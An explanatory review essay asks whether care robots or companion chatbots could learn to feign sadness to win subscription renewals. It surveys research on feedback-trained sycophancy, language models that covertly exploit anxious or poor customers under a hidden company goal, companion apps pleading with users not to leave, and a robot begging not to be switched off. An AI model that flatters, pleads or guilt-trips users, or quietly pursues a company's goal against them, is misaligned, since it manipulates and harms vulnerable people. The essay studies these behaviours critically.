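El and Zou also tested whether the gain in sales carried over to real people. In 925 comparisons, people preferred the trained Llama model's pitch 520 times, or 56%, almost the same rate as among simulated customers. But the models had no information about the individual customer and had to win over a majority. This kind of training would tend to miss a tactic that works on only one customer in ten, so it corresponds to the table row in which the robots look sad with everyone.

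### Training on real users

Companies have also trained chatbots on the reactions of real users. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta used the hearts that people can add to messages from its Meta AI chatbot. Only about one message in 1,000 gets a heart, so the researchers trained a model to predict how likely a reply was to get one. They then combined its predictions with scores for helpfulness and safety to form the reward for training a second model. In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, the version that gave hearts the most weight received 28% more of them than a version trained without the heart reward. The increases were largest in role-play, relationship support and companionship.

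This version also said goodbye more often, an unintended effect. The share of its replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%. People often add a heart when they finish a conversation, and in the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to include one. The model sometimes ended conversations for no reason, with phrases such as "sending love", and asked about half as many follow-up questions.

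Meta's test is the best evidence that training on real people can produce an affectionate display that no one designed. But the display was a farewell, almost the opposite of trying to keep the customer from leaving, because the training rewarded heart reactions instead of time or money. What a care robot learned would also depend on what its company measured.

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to ChatGPT's GPT-4o model that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. It began withdrawing the update four days later. OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward signal. It believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. OpenAI first explained publicly that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback", in a statement copied in the forum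 thread *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025).

Before the release, a small trial had looked good because users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. A robot company could make the same mistake, since a trial in which robots that acted sad won more renewals would look like a success. OpenAI changed several things at once, so the episode is weaker evidence of the effect of user feedback alone than Meta's test is. Neither company reports training its model on subscription renewals or seeing it feign sadness.

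### Which customers a language model exploits

Language models can also exploit a customer's weakness without new training if a company gives them a goal. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, tested 15 models as customer service assistants on 540 everyday decisions. They first recorded which of two options each model recommended, then secretly instructed it to promote the other. In one case, an airline customer who was short of money asked whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. The model had always recommended the refund, but when instructed to promote the voucher, it cited her tight budget as a reason to choose the voucher.

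To separate this exploitation from ordinary salesmanship, the researchers also had some customers say that they were anxious, short of money, poorly informed or without anyone to talk to, and had matched customers say the opposite. They measured how much the hidden goal increased exploitation in each group, then subtracted one increase from the other.

Twelve of the 15 models used customers' distress or financial strain to promote the company's option. In the nine open models, the hidden goal raised exploitation by 6.7 percentage points more for anxious customers than for calm ones, and by 10.4 points more for customers short of money than for those who were not. Whether customers had someone to talk to made no difference. GPT-6.1-sol rarely followed the goal.

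The result for customers with nobody to talk to counts against assuming that a language model will single out isolated people by default. However, a robot trained on renewals could learn to target them by trial and error, whatever the model did before. A single sentence in a chat is also a poor substitute for isolation that a robot observes over months. *CogManip* (2026), a benchmark of manipulation in longer conversations, suggests that instructing a model to pursue a goal may also push it towards covert emotional control. If so, a company that told its robots to maximise renewals might get emotional pressure without training them on any customer data.

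### Renewals are rare and late

The strongest reason to doubt that a robot would learn this from renewals is that they provide little information. A customer on a six-month lease makes two decisions a year, each after thousands of exchanges with the robot, and the algorithm has to work out which exchanges affected the decision. When Williams and colleagues trained models on conversations of up to ten steps, the training was so unstable that it produced little more harm than training on one or two steps. Han and colleagues warn that long-term outcomes such as retention can be much harder to model than immediate reactions.

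A company with a small fleet might learn that sadness works on isolated customers before it learns that sadness puts others off. By the usual statistical standards, the company in the invented example could detect the jump from 80% to 95% among isolated customers by comparing about 75 who saw the display with 75 who did not. To detect the fall from 80% to 78% among the others, it would need about 6,500 customers in each group.

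Companies can avoid the delay by using a proxy, a measure that is available sooner and tends to correlate with the outcome they want, such as conversation length or ratings, which are available every day. Han and colleagues found that when the share of hearts on a user's first day was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher. They don't establish that the hearts made people stay, but a company can use hearts as a reward without knowing whether they do.

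A company can also build its own proxy. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) describes a simulator trained on large logs of user behaviour to predict how people will engage. Its predictions improved with longer histories of each user. A robot company with months of records from each home could use a similar model to estimate each customer's chance of renewing, and reward the robots every day for raising that estimate. But the robots might then learn to exploit the model's errors, raising the estimate without necessarily making customers more likely to renew.

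Proxies make it easier for a robot to learn some form of emotional pressure, but they also change which form it is likely to learn. If the robot is rewarded for longer conversations, it seems unlikely to learn to look sad when its lease is about to end, because the date doesn't affect the reward. It might instead learn to look sad whenever its owner ends a conversation. This could be worse for her, since she would face it every day instead of twice a year.

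### Robots that do not learn from customers' decisions

Many robots could not learn this way because their makers do not train them on customers' decisions. When a 1X employee operates a NEO remotely, for example, the session provides data about chores. A company might also buy the language model its robots use for conversation and never retrain it, in which case the robots could not learn from renewals that appearing sad makes customers more likely to renew.

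These robots could still pick up emotional habits elsewhere. The developer may have trained the language model on other users' reactions, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026), a critique of language models as a source of mental health support, notes that flattering responses may emerge from training without anyone designing them.

The company could also select behaviour by hand, by trying, say, four personalities on different customers and keeping the one with the most renewals. This would be a slower, manual version of what the algorithm does, and managers could choose a sad personality without knowing why it performed well. In the invented example, the sad version would lose such a trial by 797 renewals to 800. It would win if the company served enough isolated people, or if the company chose a personality separately for customers who live alone.

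### Experiments with physical robots

No published experiment appears to have trained a physical robot to display sadness in order to secure renewals, but researchers have tested parts of the mechanism on real machines. In *Learning on the Job*, Del Duchetto and Hanheide (2022) used reinforcement learning on Lindsey, a robot that gives tours of an archaeology museum in Lincoln, England. Lindsey's software estimated visitors' engagement from camera images about once a second and used the estimate as a reward. Over a couple of months, the robot learned which exhibit to visit next and when to describe one in more detail. Visitors then saw 22.8% more exhibits per tour than under the original fixed routine.

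Del Duchetto and Hanheide acknowledge that Lindsey's reward implicitly favoured longer tours, because every step of a tour earned something. That does little harm in a museum, where visitors can walk away, but a similar reward in a companion robot would favour keeping its owner talking. Lindsey could not learn to look sad, however, because its actions were limited to things like moving to an exhibit and describing it.

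Other robots have learned which emotions to show. *Personalized Behaviour Models* (2022), a survey of robots for autism therapy, describes one that played a game with children and learned how cheerful and engaged to appear. It was rewarded for the child's engagement and positive emotion. *On the impact of robot personalization on human-robot interaction* (2024) lists a similar system, a language tutor called Tega that adapted its emotional responses to each child, and reports significant increases in children's engagement and positive emotion.

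So a physical robot can learn to use emotional displays to influence people. But these robots had an educational or therapeutic purpose, and their reward arrived within seconds or minutes. A reward for the user's positive emotion would also tend to discourage sad displays, since making someone feel guilty would lower the reward. A reward for renewals would not discourage them in this way, but it can reinforce sadness only if people who see a sad robot become more likely to keep it.

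## Companion apps that plead with users not to leave

Companion apps are chatbots that companies market as friends, partners or confidants. They have no body, but some of them already plead with users who try to leave, which makes them the closest existing thing to the hypothetical care robot. Replika and Chai, two of the best known, have millions of active users. In the main study of this behaviour, Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and his colleagues Zeliha Oğuz-Uğuralp and Ahmet Kaan-Uğuralp audited six apps and then ran experiments with more than 3,000 American adults.

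The researchers focused on the goodbye because it shows a company that a user is about to leave. Depending on the data, 11% to 20% of users say goodbye before leaving a chat, according to Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025). After long conversations on some apps, more than half do. De Freitas points out that a company whose app earns money from engagement will be tempted to use that moment to delay the user.

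### How often the apps plead

For the audit, a GPT model played the user and exchanged four pairs of messages with each companion. The researchers then sent a goodbye, such as "I think I'll log off now", and recorded the reply. They did this 200 times on each app and sorted the replies by hand.

PolyBuzz tried to keep the user from leaving in 59% of its replies, Talkie in 57%, Replika in 31%, Character.ai in 26.5% and Chai in 13.5%. Flourish, a mental health and wellness app, never did. Press reports usually quote an average of 37.4%, which excludes Flourish and so covers 1,000 replies. Including Flourish lowers the average to about 31%.

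Only some of these replies resemble feigned sadness. The researchers found six tactics. The most common, used in 34% of the manipulative replies, was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon ("You're leaving already?"). A friend might say the same, and not everyone would call it manipulation. The tactic closest to the hypothetical case was to imply that the user's leaving would hurt the chatbot. It appeared in 21% of the manipulative replies, or about 8% of all replies from the five apps. In the other four tactics, the chatbot pressed for an answer, hinted at something worth staying for, ignored the goodbye or role-played holding the user back by force.

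The apps pleaded after only four exchanges with a stranger, so the pleading did not depend on a long relationship. The researchers conclude that it is part of the apps' default behaviour. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, however, they talked to popular characters, some of which may be clingy or possessive by design. The audit also did not establish whether the pleading came from training, developers' instructions or imitation of human conversation, so it cannot confirm that any app learned to plead because pleading kept customers. Flourish shows that a companion app can let people go, although it is only one app.

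### What a plea does when someone is leaving

In the first experiment, 1,161 adults chatted for 15 minutes with Jessie, a companion the researchers had built on GPT-4. Each participant then sent a goodbye and received one of six randomly assigned replies. They could then end the conversation or continue for up to ten more minutes.

| Jessie's reply to the goodbye | Average messages sent afterwards | Average seconds spent afterwards |
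|---|---|---|
| Wishes the user a calm and peaceful day | 0.23 | 15.9 |
| Has "one more thing" to say first | 3.60 | 97.8 |
| Grabs the user's arm, in role-play, and refuses | 1.59 | 63.3 |
| Complains of not getting an answer | 1.46 | 55.1 |
| Suggests the user is leaving too soon | 0.98 | 43.1 |
| "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" | 0.93 | 41.7 |

Every manipulative reply kept people longer than the neutral one. The "up to 14-fold" increase in the headlines came from the promise of one more thing, which works by making people curious. The plea closest to feigned sadness had the smallest effect of the five, with people sending Jessie less than one extra message and staying about 26 extra seconds on average. Individual times varied widely, which suggests that many people left almost immediately while a few stayed for minutes.

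To find out why people stayed, the researchers asked them how angry, curious, guilty and entertained they had felt on reading the reply, then tested which feelings could statistically account for the extra engagement. Guilt and enjoyment accounted for none of it. Anger accounted for some of the extra messages and words but not the extra time, as one would expect if people were sending short retorts. Curiosity explained the success of the "one more thing" reply. After the needy plea, curiosity had the opposite effect, perhaps because the plea put people off.

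The result for guilt matters most for the care robot, whose sadness is supposed to make its owner feel sorry or guilty. De Freitas and colleagues had doubted beforehand that guilt would play much part. People usually feel it within an established relationship, and these participants had known Jessie for only 15 minutes. The experiment therefore does not support the idea that a chatbot can use guilt to make a stranger stay, but it does not show whether guilt would work after a year of daily contact.

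Politeness kept some people talking even when they had no bond with the chatbot. The researchers read 250 conversations in which the participant wrote at least one more message after the chatbot tried to stop them leaving. Of those who answered the needy plea, 54.2% were polite and 20.8% pushed back, including one who told the chatbot, Jessie, that it was about to stop existing. When the chatbot begged another participant repeatedly, they assured it that it had been "more than enough". Across all the tactics, about three-quarters repeated that they were leaving. A customer could be polite to a robot in the same way on its first day, but a sentence or two of politeness is unlikely to keep her paying fees for another six months.

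The experiment has two weaknesses that probably affect the size of these effects. Participants said goodbye because they were instructed to, whereas real users may need to be somewhere. Each tactic also had only one wording, and all five invited a reply more strongly than the neutral farewell did, which may explain some of the increase. A friendly question about the user's dinner plans would have been a useful comparison, since it invites a reply without emotional pressure.

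A second experiment, with 1,160 adults, varied how long people talked before saying goodbye. The "one more thing" reply, which appeals to curiosity, worked equally well after five minutes and after fifteen. De Freitas told Harvard Gazette that the tactics work on the general population even after five minutes, and that nobody should feel immune. His claim is fair for curiosity, the only tactic in this experiment, but the researchers did not test whether a plea works after five minutes. They also accept that guilt might become more effective in much longer or more intimate conversations, and comparing five minutes with fifteen provides little evidence about that.

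People may resist manipulation more once they recognise it. According to the HBS AI Institute's *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, an August 2026 summary of the research, curiosity is less effective at keeping people from leaving when they perceive an intention to manipulate them. This defence would be weaker against a robot whose behaviour changed gradually over months, because its owner might never notice the tactic.

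### Whether pleading drives customers away

A company that leases robots cares more about renewals than about a few extra seconds of use, and the evidence suggests that a sad display at parting could hurt renewals. In the last experiment, 1,137 adults read a short exchange with a companion from an invented company and rated their reactions on a scale from 0 to 100. Their average intention to stop using the app was 45.6 after a neutral farewell and 70.0 after the needy plea. Only the reply in which the companion role-played restraining the user produced a higher average, 73.8.

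The needy plea also made people more inclined to warn others about the app (62.1, compared with 35.5) and to hold the company liable (75.7, compared with 58.0). The strongest predictor of these reactions was how manipulative people thought the reply was. "One more thing" did not significantly increase any of these measures, even though it had kept people in the chat longest.

If robot owners reacted like these participants, training on renewals would remove the sad display instead of spreading it. A robot rewarded for longer conversations would gain more by holding back news at bedtime than by looking hurt, and fewer people would object. So the hypothetical case may be wrong to focus on sadness rather than curiosity. An owner could lose an hour of sleep listening to a robot's unfinished stories and think of the robot only as good company.

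But these participants were imagining an app they had never used, and people who say they would quit often don't. Someone with a real attachment may put up with much more. Researchers at the Indian Institute of Management in Lucknow analysed more than 157,000 reviews of Replika and found that users who described addictive behaviour or an unhealthy attachment still rated the app highly (The Indian Express, *AI app addiction raises alarms for mental health, IIM Lucknow study reveals*). The reviewers were self-selected, and the reviews do not isolate the effect of pleading, but they suggest that a company could harm some of its customers without its ratings falling.

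The averages may also hide a minority who respond differently, like the isolated customers in the invented example. The experiment did not separate isolated participants from the rest, so it does not show whether sadness works better on them.

### Pleading within an established relationship

People who already have a bond with a chatbot describe its pleas very differently from the participants who met Jessie. IBTimes UK's *AI Breakups Are Leaving People Totally Shattered* describes a married Danish man in his fifties, whom it calls Martin, who tried to end a relationship with an AI character called Quinn. Quinn replied with pleas such as "Keep me anyway". Martin knew software had generated the words, yet part of him felt that someone he loved was begging him to stay. After the break-up he shook, cried and slept badly.

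Two studies from 2026 suggest that he is not alone. The same article describes a University of Washington study of 16 young adults in romantic relationships with AI companions. Some of the companions pleaded for affection, and one generated a threat of suicide after its user suggested breaking up. A team led from Carnegie Mellon University interviewed another 16 people who had struggled to give up their companions, and analysed 2,782 Reddit posts. Both studies were preprints that had not yet been peer reviewed. Both teams deliberately looked for people with intense relationships or difficulty leaving, so the studies can't show how common his experience is.

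Researchers at the universities of Surrey and Cardiff came closer to measuring the effect of feigned sadness when they read 1,131 posts on a Replika forum and surveyed 610 American adults who had used companion apps. Users felt more vulnerable when a companion seemed to need them, expressed sadness at their absence or made them feel obliged to stay, according to Tribuna do Paraná's *Usuários de IA criam laços emocionais e temem perder companheiros "imaginários"*. Many worried that the companion depended on them. Guilt of this sort did not affect people's behaviour after 15 minutes with Jessie.

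In the survey, people who saw their companion as emotionally capable also tended to report better well-being, along with greater vulnerability. Those who found it warm and caring reported better well-being and less vulnerability. Apparent warmth and apparent need may therefore have different effects, and a company could in principle offer a companion that seems warm without seeming needy. However, these are associations at one point in time, and users who already felt insecure may have been quicker to read need into what their companion said.

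Apparent need may be powerful partly because people want to give care as well as receive it. In a May 2026 working paper, summarised in the HBS AI Institute's *The Attachment Science Behind AI Companions*, De Freitas argues that AI companions engage the psychological systems that govern how humans express and receive care. Tamagotchis, the electronic pets of the 1990s that children had to feed, did something similar with simple graphics. *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* (Karpas, 2026) places them at the start of a line of machines designed to make people respond to their needs. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) lists a tendency to make users protective among the traits that could do harm.

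This could matter a lot for an 82-year-old who has spent much of her life looking after other people. A robot that seemed to need her might give her back a role she misses. She might then renew because sending the robot back seemed unkind, even if she no longer wanted its help.

### Fear of losing the companion

She would lose the robot at the end of a lease whether or not it looked sad, and the apps provide some evidence of how such a loss feels. In February 2023, Replika's maker suddenly removed erotic role-play from the app. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced the model behind ChatGPT with GPT-5, which many users found colder. De Freitas and another group of colleagues compared a total of 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after each change. The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% on the Replika forum and from 20% to 33% on the ChatGPT forum, according to Harvard Gazette's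 *Chatbot attachment issues* (2026).

Users wrote that their companion was gone or had become someone else. Of the posts expressing this loss, about 20% of those about Replika and 15% of those about ChatGPT also mentioned mental health, with words such as "depressed" or "can't cope". Negative posts on the Replika forum remained elevated on 29 of the following 30 days, according to Infobae's *Por qué las actualizaciones de chatbots emocionales pueden tener impacto* (2026). The team also surveyed active Replika users, who expected to grieve more for their companion than for a car, a favourite app or any other inanimate thing listed.

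People who post on these forums are probably heavier users than most, and a language model sorted the posts, with a manual check of 350. The researchers counted words and did not diagnose anyone. But if even a small share of robot owners felt this way, the approach of a renewal date would already put pressure on them. The robot's display of sadness would add to that pressure, and a company would struggle to tell which had led a customer to renew. It could credit the display with renewals that came from fear of losing the robot.

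### Dependence over weeks and months

A customer's ability to resist a plea probably depends on how much she already relies on the companion. De Freitas says in Harvard Gazette's *When lonely hearts turn to AI* (2026) that people feel less lonely after talking to a caring chatbot, but he calls this relief temporary. Over longer periods, a companion can be comforting but also hard to give up. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) describes interviews in which Replika users valued the app's friendship and support, while some became strongly dependent and had difficulty disengaging. It calls this pattern ambivalent.

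In the best-controlled study, which lasted four weeks, the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI randomly assigned people to use ChatGPT by text or by one of two voices, and to have different kinds of conversation. According to the summary in *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026), both the mode and the type of conversation influenced emotional dependence. People who had trusted the chatbot more at the start, or found it more socially attractive, tended to become more dependent.

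In *Human-AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad* (2025), participants who used the chatbot most ended the month lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable with other people. But participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use. Those with the worst outcomes had often used companion chatbots before, or were prone to attachment and saw little of other people. The same group may also be more likely to respond to a robot that acts sad, and a company could target them for that reason.

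*Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed people for much longer, surveying 1,182 users of Character.AI and reaching 439 of them again about a year later. Using the chatbot for companionship predicted lower well-being, a link mediated by less contact with other people. This fits the worry that a companion displaces human company, but a survey cannot rule out that some users' lives were getting worse for other reasons. Almost two-thirds did not answer the second time, and the statistical correction for this helps only if its model of who drops out is right.

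These studies measured dependence on a chatbot and did not test whether pleading increases it. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) notes that people tend to attach themselves to partners who seem safe and reliable. Pleading may even work against attachment, because it makes a companion seem less safe and reliable. Many users do eventually leave. Of the 439 people who answered both surveys, 108 had stopped using chatbots altogether by the second.

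## Laboratory experiments with robots that show emotion

Laboratory experiments on robots' emotional displays show most clearly that a physical robot can persuade some people to leave it on by begging not to be switched off, at least when leaving it on has no downside for them. The effect looks bigger than that of the chatbot Jessie's needy farewell, but the experiments measured different things. There is much less evidence that robots' emotional displays change people's opinions, or their decisions when more is at stake. It is also unclear how much a robot's body adds to the effect of its words.

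### A robot that begs to stay on

*Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching* (Horstmann, Bock and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment at the University of Duisburg-Essen in Germany with 85 people, nearly all of them students, and a small humanoid robot called NAO. Each participant spent about ten minutes with NAO, first planning a week of activities and then answering questions such as whether they preferred pizza or pasta. A researcher in another room secretly controlled what NAO said. Afterwards, a voice from a loudspeaker told participants that they could switch the robot off if they wanted to. For 43 randomly chosen participants, NAO then cried out, "No! Please do not switch me off!" and said it was scared that it would stay dark. For the other 42, it did not object.

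Of the 43 people who heard the plea, 30 switched the robot off and 13 (30%) left it on, compared with one of the 42 (2%) who left it on without hearing the plea. The difference is 28 percentage points, but with so few participants the true effect could plausibly be from about 13 to 42 points.

Fourteen people left NAO on, and when the researchers asked them why, some gave several reasons. Eight felt sorry for it, and six did not want to act against its will. Others said the choice was theirs, wondered whether the robot would go on talking to them, or worried about doing something wrong. One man wrote that he would have felt guilty, but in the Jessie experiment, guilt accounted for none of the extra messages or time. People's own explanations are weak evidence, since they may not know why they acted, but these suggest that pity and guilt can affect what people do when a robot says it is afraid.

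Some participants had met a friendly NAO, which joked that it had once eaten a pizza as big as itself and said it was looking forward to its birthday. Others had met a matter-of-fact NAO that only recorded their answers. Horstmann and colleagues expected people to be more reluctant to switch off the friendly robot, but friendliness made no significant difference to how many left it on. Among those who tried to switch it off, people hesitated longest after the matter-of-fact robot's plea.

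| Average seconds before trying to switch NAO off | NAO begged | NAO did not object |
|---|---|---|
| After a friendly conversation | 6.2 | 5.1 |
| After a matter-of-fact conversation | 14.4 | 4.3 |

The researchers suggest that people needed time to make sense of an outburst from a robot that had shown no emotion before. If so, hesitation is a poor measure of sympathy. Hesitation times in that group also varied widely, so a few very slow people may have raised the average considerably.

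Participants liked the friendly NAO more, and those who liked the robot more felt slightly more stressed after the decision but did not hesitate longer. If the same is true of care robots, a customer who is fond of her robot might cancel as readily as anyone else but feel worse about it, and a company that tracked only renewals would miss that harm.

The plea had no detectable effect on how long participants hesitated if they had strongly negative attitudes to robots or little enthusiasm for technology. People who lease a care robot presumably dislike robots less than average, so they may respond more strongly to such a plea than the general population.

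However, leaving NAO on for a few more minutes was free, whereas keeping a robot for six more months at NEO's subscription price would cost about $3,000. Some of the 13 people who left NAO on would surely have chosen differently if they had been paying, but we can't estimate how many from the experiment.

### When a person gives the instruction

People seem to ignore a robot's distress more easily when another person tells them what to do. *Daisy, Daisy, Give me your answer do!* (Bartneck, van der Hoek and colleagues, 2007) reports an earlier experiment on switching off a robot. Participants played the code-breaking game Mastermind with iCat, a cat-like desktop robot made by Philips. The researchers varied how intelligent iCat's suggestions were and how agreeable it was (IEEE Spectrum, *Good news humans have trouble killing robots*). People took 34.5 seconds on average to switch off the intelligent,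 agreeable version, and 11.8 seconds to switch off the version that was neither.

All the participants eventually switched iCat off. According to Popular Science's *Humans have a hard time 'killing' robots*, the robot begged for its life, but a scientist stood by and made them go through with it. Horstmann and colleagues note that this study did not test the added effect of a robot's objection. It shows that a robot's earlier behaviour can make people take longer to switch it off, even though they still do so.

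Bartneck and other colleagues also adapted Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which a researcher tells participants to give stronger and stronger electric shocks to a "student" who only pretends to be in pain. Horstmann and colleagues report that when the student was a robot, every participant went up to the maximum voltage, compared with 40% in Milgram's corresponding experiment with a person. The participants did so even though they felt uncomfortable and showed compassion for the robot.

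In the hypothetical case, then, the woman's daughter might cancel out the robot's influence by telling her to end the lease. An isolated customer may have nobody to tell her that. Some people will also side with the robot. According to Oberlender and Erel (2025), in *It was Tragic*, an experiment by Őrsi and colleagues found that people with positive attitudes to robots were more likely to grant a robot's request to stay on, even though it contradicted a human instruction.

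Shutting down a robot can upset people even if the robot never begs them not to. Oberlender and Erel had 40 students sort screws for about two minutes beside an industrial robot arm. A hidden operator moved the arm so that it seemed interested in their work. A researcher then asked the students to switch the arm off to stop it overheating. For half of them, all the motors cut out at once, which is how robots usually shut down, and the arm collapsed. For the other half, the arm slowly folded in on itself before the motors stopped.

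Of the 20 students who saw the arm collapse, 17 described it in negative terms, such as "dying" or "lifeless". Three of the 20 who saw it fold up used negative terms, and most of the rest said things like "it was going to sleep". Students also rated the folding arm as more likeable, more lifelike and more intelligent. The differences were about 0.6 to 0.8 standard deviations, which researchers usually class as medium to large.

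A care robot's manufacturer also decides what its shutdown looks like. An owner who had seen her robot collapse when its battery ran out might dread sending it back, even if it had never said anything sad. But the students saw the movement only after they had pressed the switch, so the experiment did not test whether seeing it would have changed their decision.

### Emotional expression and persuasion

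A robot that seems to have feelings is not necessarily more persuasive. In *The Impact of Adaptive Emotional Alignment on Mental State Attribution*, Buracchio, Callegari and colleagues (2025) had the robot NAO talk to university students in Turin for 15 to 20 minutes about how they studied for exams. NAO told them to sleep seven to nine hours and drink coffee in moderation. In the emotional version, software estimated the feeling in each of the student's answers, and NAO matched it with one of eight wordings of its next line and a corresponding eye colour. In the neutral version, NAO's wording showed no emotion and its eyes stayed dark. The researchers recruited 42 students and analysed 34 of them, 19 with the emotional robot and 15 with the neutral one.

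The emotional robot did not change students' opinions more. Before and after the conversation, students rated their agreement with six statements about sleep and caffeine on a seven-point scale. The paper reports one change as significant, which is that students who had met the emotional robot agreed more that moderate caffeine helps performance (from 2.9 to 3.6). But it gives a p-value of 0.158 for that change, well above the usual threshold of 0.05, so the change was not statistically significant. The researchers also offered everyone a drink afterwards, and the two groups did not differ significantly in whether they chose one with caffeine.

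Eight of the 27 students originally assigned to the emotional robot said they might change how they studied, compared with none of the 15 who met the neutral one. This is one hint that the emotional robot influenced students, but they said so immediately after the conversation, and saying it is much easier than doing it. The researchers did not follow up with them.

The students did rate the emotional robot as more emotionally responsive, by more than one standard deviation, and they attributed more emotions to it. The paper reports that they also attributed more intentions to it, but the test statistic given is too small to support this. So the woman in the hypothetical case might believe that her robot was sad and still send it back.

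However, with only 34 people, this experiment would reliably have detected only a large persuasive effect, of about one standard deviation. A much smaller effect could still be profitable for a company with thousands of customers. The experiment also did not test a robot pleading for itself, which is when pity would be most likely to make it more persuasive. NAO instead gave health advice and mirrored the students' own moods.

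Some people may not notice that a robot looks sad. In *The Effects of Android Robots Displaying Emotion on Humans*, Hille, Bürvenich and colleagues (2023) had eight people over 60 and four people with a professional view of older adults' needs talk for about half an hour with an android that looked like a young woman. Hidden researchers wrote its lines and controlled its expressions, which could show joy, sadness, anger or surprise. In interviews afterwards, most participants remembered only the smile, and three recalled sadness or surprise. The researchers explain that the conversations gave the android more occasions to smile than to look sad.

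One of the professionals said that the smile had encouraged her to keep talking. The study had no comparison group, so it cannot establish that the smile had this effect, but it does suggest a practical limit on feigned sadness. An owner may miss a brief look of sadness, so training on renewals would reinforce sadness that people notice instead.

A robot can show sadness without a movable face. Hille and colleagues cite an experiment in which NAO, whose face is fixed, conveyed emotions through body language, so current robots could easily lower their heads as in the hypothetical case. People may also respond kindly to such a display. Horstmann and colleagues describe earlier work in which people reacted with compassion when a robot called Sparky appeared sad, nervous or afraid.

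### Expressive robots that make mistakes

In *Multilevel dynamics of the brain, hormones, mind, and behavior*, a 2026 paper in Science Robotics, Topoglu, Krueger and colleagues used the humanoid Pepper to test designers' common assumption that an expressive robot will keep people's trust when it makes mistakes. Fifty men each spent about two and a half hours with Pepper, chatting about topics like travel and music and making decisions together, according to George Mason University's *When robot breaks your trust your brain knows it*. Pepper gestured, nodded and made eye contact with some of the men, but stayed motionless with others. The interactions began smoothly, then the researchers had Pepper interrupt people and push illogical suggestions.

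Four of the researchers describe the results in *Why a friendlier robot loses your trust faster when It messes up* (Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues, 2026). Pepper's errors reduced both trust in the robot and its influence on decisions, whether or not it was expressive. The article gives no figures to support the title's claim that trust falls faster when the robot is friendlier.

People processed the errors differently depending on whether Pepper was expressive or motionless. When the expressive Pepper made errors, activity rose in two regions at the front of the brain, one that detects broken expectations and one that helps people infer what others intend. The two regions also began to work more closely together. This coordinated activity predicted a rise in oxytocin, a hormone best known for its role in bonding. The more a person's oxytocin rose, the less they trusted the robot and the less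 often they took its advice. The motionless Pepper's errors did not produce the same coordination. Ayaz and colleagues conclude that people treat a motionless robot's error as a malfunction and an expressive robot's error as a social offence.

Drexel University's *An Expressive Robot Has More to Lose When It Makes Mistakes* reports that people's loss of trust in the expressive robot also "carried through to what people actually did". Both versions lost influence, so this presumably means that the expressive Pepper was the only one for which a person's drop in trust predicted how much less they followed its advice. The researchers measured oxytocin but did not manipulate it, so the hormone may accompany suspicion without causing it. All the participants were young men.

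Making a robot more expressive is therefore a commercial risk for a company. An owner who sees its sadness as a trick or as bad manners may judge it as harshly as she would a manipulative acquaintance. People who read the companion app's needy plea reacted similarly, saying they would stop using the app. However, Pepper's offences were obvious, whereas a robot that lowers its head at breakfast breaks no rule of conversation, and its owner may never think of the gesture as an error.

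### Whether the robot has to look human

People can feel betrayed by a robot that looks nothing like a person. In *Scammed By Robots*, Heimann Saadon, Megidish and Erel had 48 people play a card-guessing game with two robots that resembled desk lamps and could not speak. A "dealer" robot moved as if shuffling three cards on a tablet, and an "adviser" robot pressed a button to recommend one. Participants bet chocolate coins on where the ace was. They were free to ignore the advice, but only two tested it.

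For half the participants, the adviser was right in all ten rounds. For the other half, it was right in the first nine rounds and wrong in the last, which was double or nothing. These participants lost all their coins, and the two lamps turned towards each other and bobbed as if celebrating.

Sixteen of the 24 losers said the robots had worked together to deceive them, and only two said the adviser had made a mistake. One woman said it had "back-stabbed" her. The losers also had more negative attitudes to robots in general than the winners did, by about one standard deviation on two of the three scales and 0.6 on the third. The researchers measured these attitudes immediately after the game, so the difference may have been due to a passing mood.

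The losers experienced bad advice, a loss and a celebration together. No group lost its coins without the celebration, so some of the anger may have been about losing. The experiment shows that people can see malice in a robot without human form. Because it had no humanoid version for comparison, it does not show whether human form would have made them angrier or easier to fool.

People trusted the adviser lamp because it had been right nine times in a row, whereas the humanoids that worry Lemaignan and colleagues are trusted on sight. A care robot of any shape that had fetched the right tablets every morning for a year would have a much longer record, and its owner might extend that trust to what it appeared to feel.

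The experiment with the industrial arm supports the same conclusion. The arm had no face, yet all 40 students described its shutdown as something a living thing might do. Oberlender and Erel expect the effect to be stronger with more humanoid robots, but say researchers still need to test this.

Few studies in this research directly compare different robot bodies. Bartneck, Kanda and colleagues showed some people iCat and others Robovie II, a wheeled humanoid, and measured how lifelike and intelligent each robot seemed. Horstmann and colleagues cite work by the same team for the view that a robot's behaviour matters more than its body in making it seem alive. On that view, the plea would matter more than the shape of the robot making it. But a robot that seems alive does not necessarily influence people, and a comparison of two robots cannot isolate the effect of human form, because they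 also differ in size, movement and many other ways.

Comparing separate experiments is even less reliable. In a study that Heimann Saadon and colleagues describe, a humanoid cheated at rock-paper-scissors by declaring itself the winner of rounds it had lost. Participants found it more engaging than a fair robot and attributed greater mental abilities to it, whereas people saw the treacherous lamp as less competent. Human form might explain the difference, but so might the games, since the humanoid cheated openly and the lamp made people lose their winnings.

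### Whether a body adds to the effect of the words

The cleanest way to isolate the effect of a body would be to have the same character make the same plea in the same voice, from a robot for some people and from a screen for others. None of the experiments above did this. NAO's plea changed the decisions of more than a quarter of those who heard it, while Jessie's barely delayed people, but the two experiments differed in other ways too. NAO said aloud that it was afraid of the dark, and its participants were deciding whether to switch it off, whereas Jessie typed that it needed the user, and its participants were only ending a chat. Any of these differences could explain the result even if the body had no effect.

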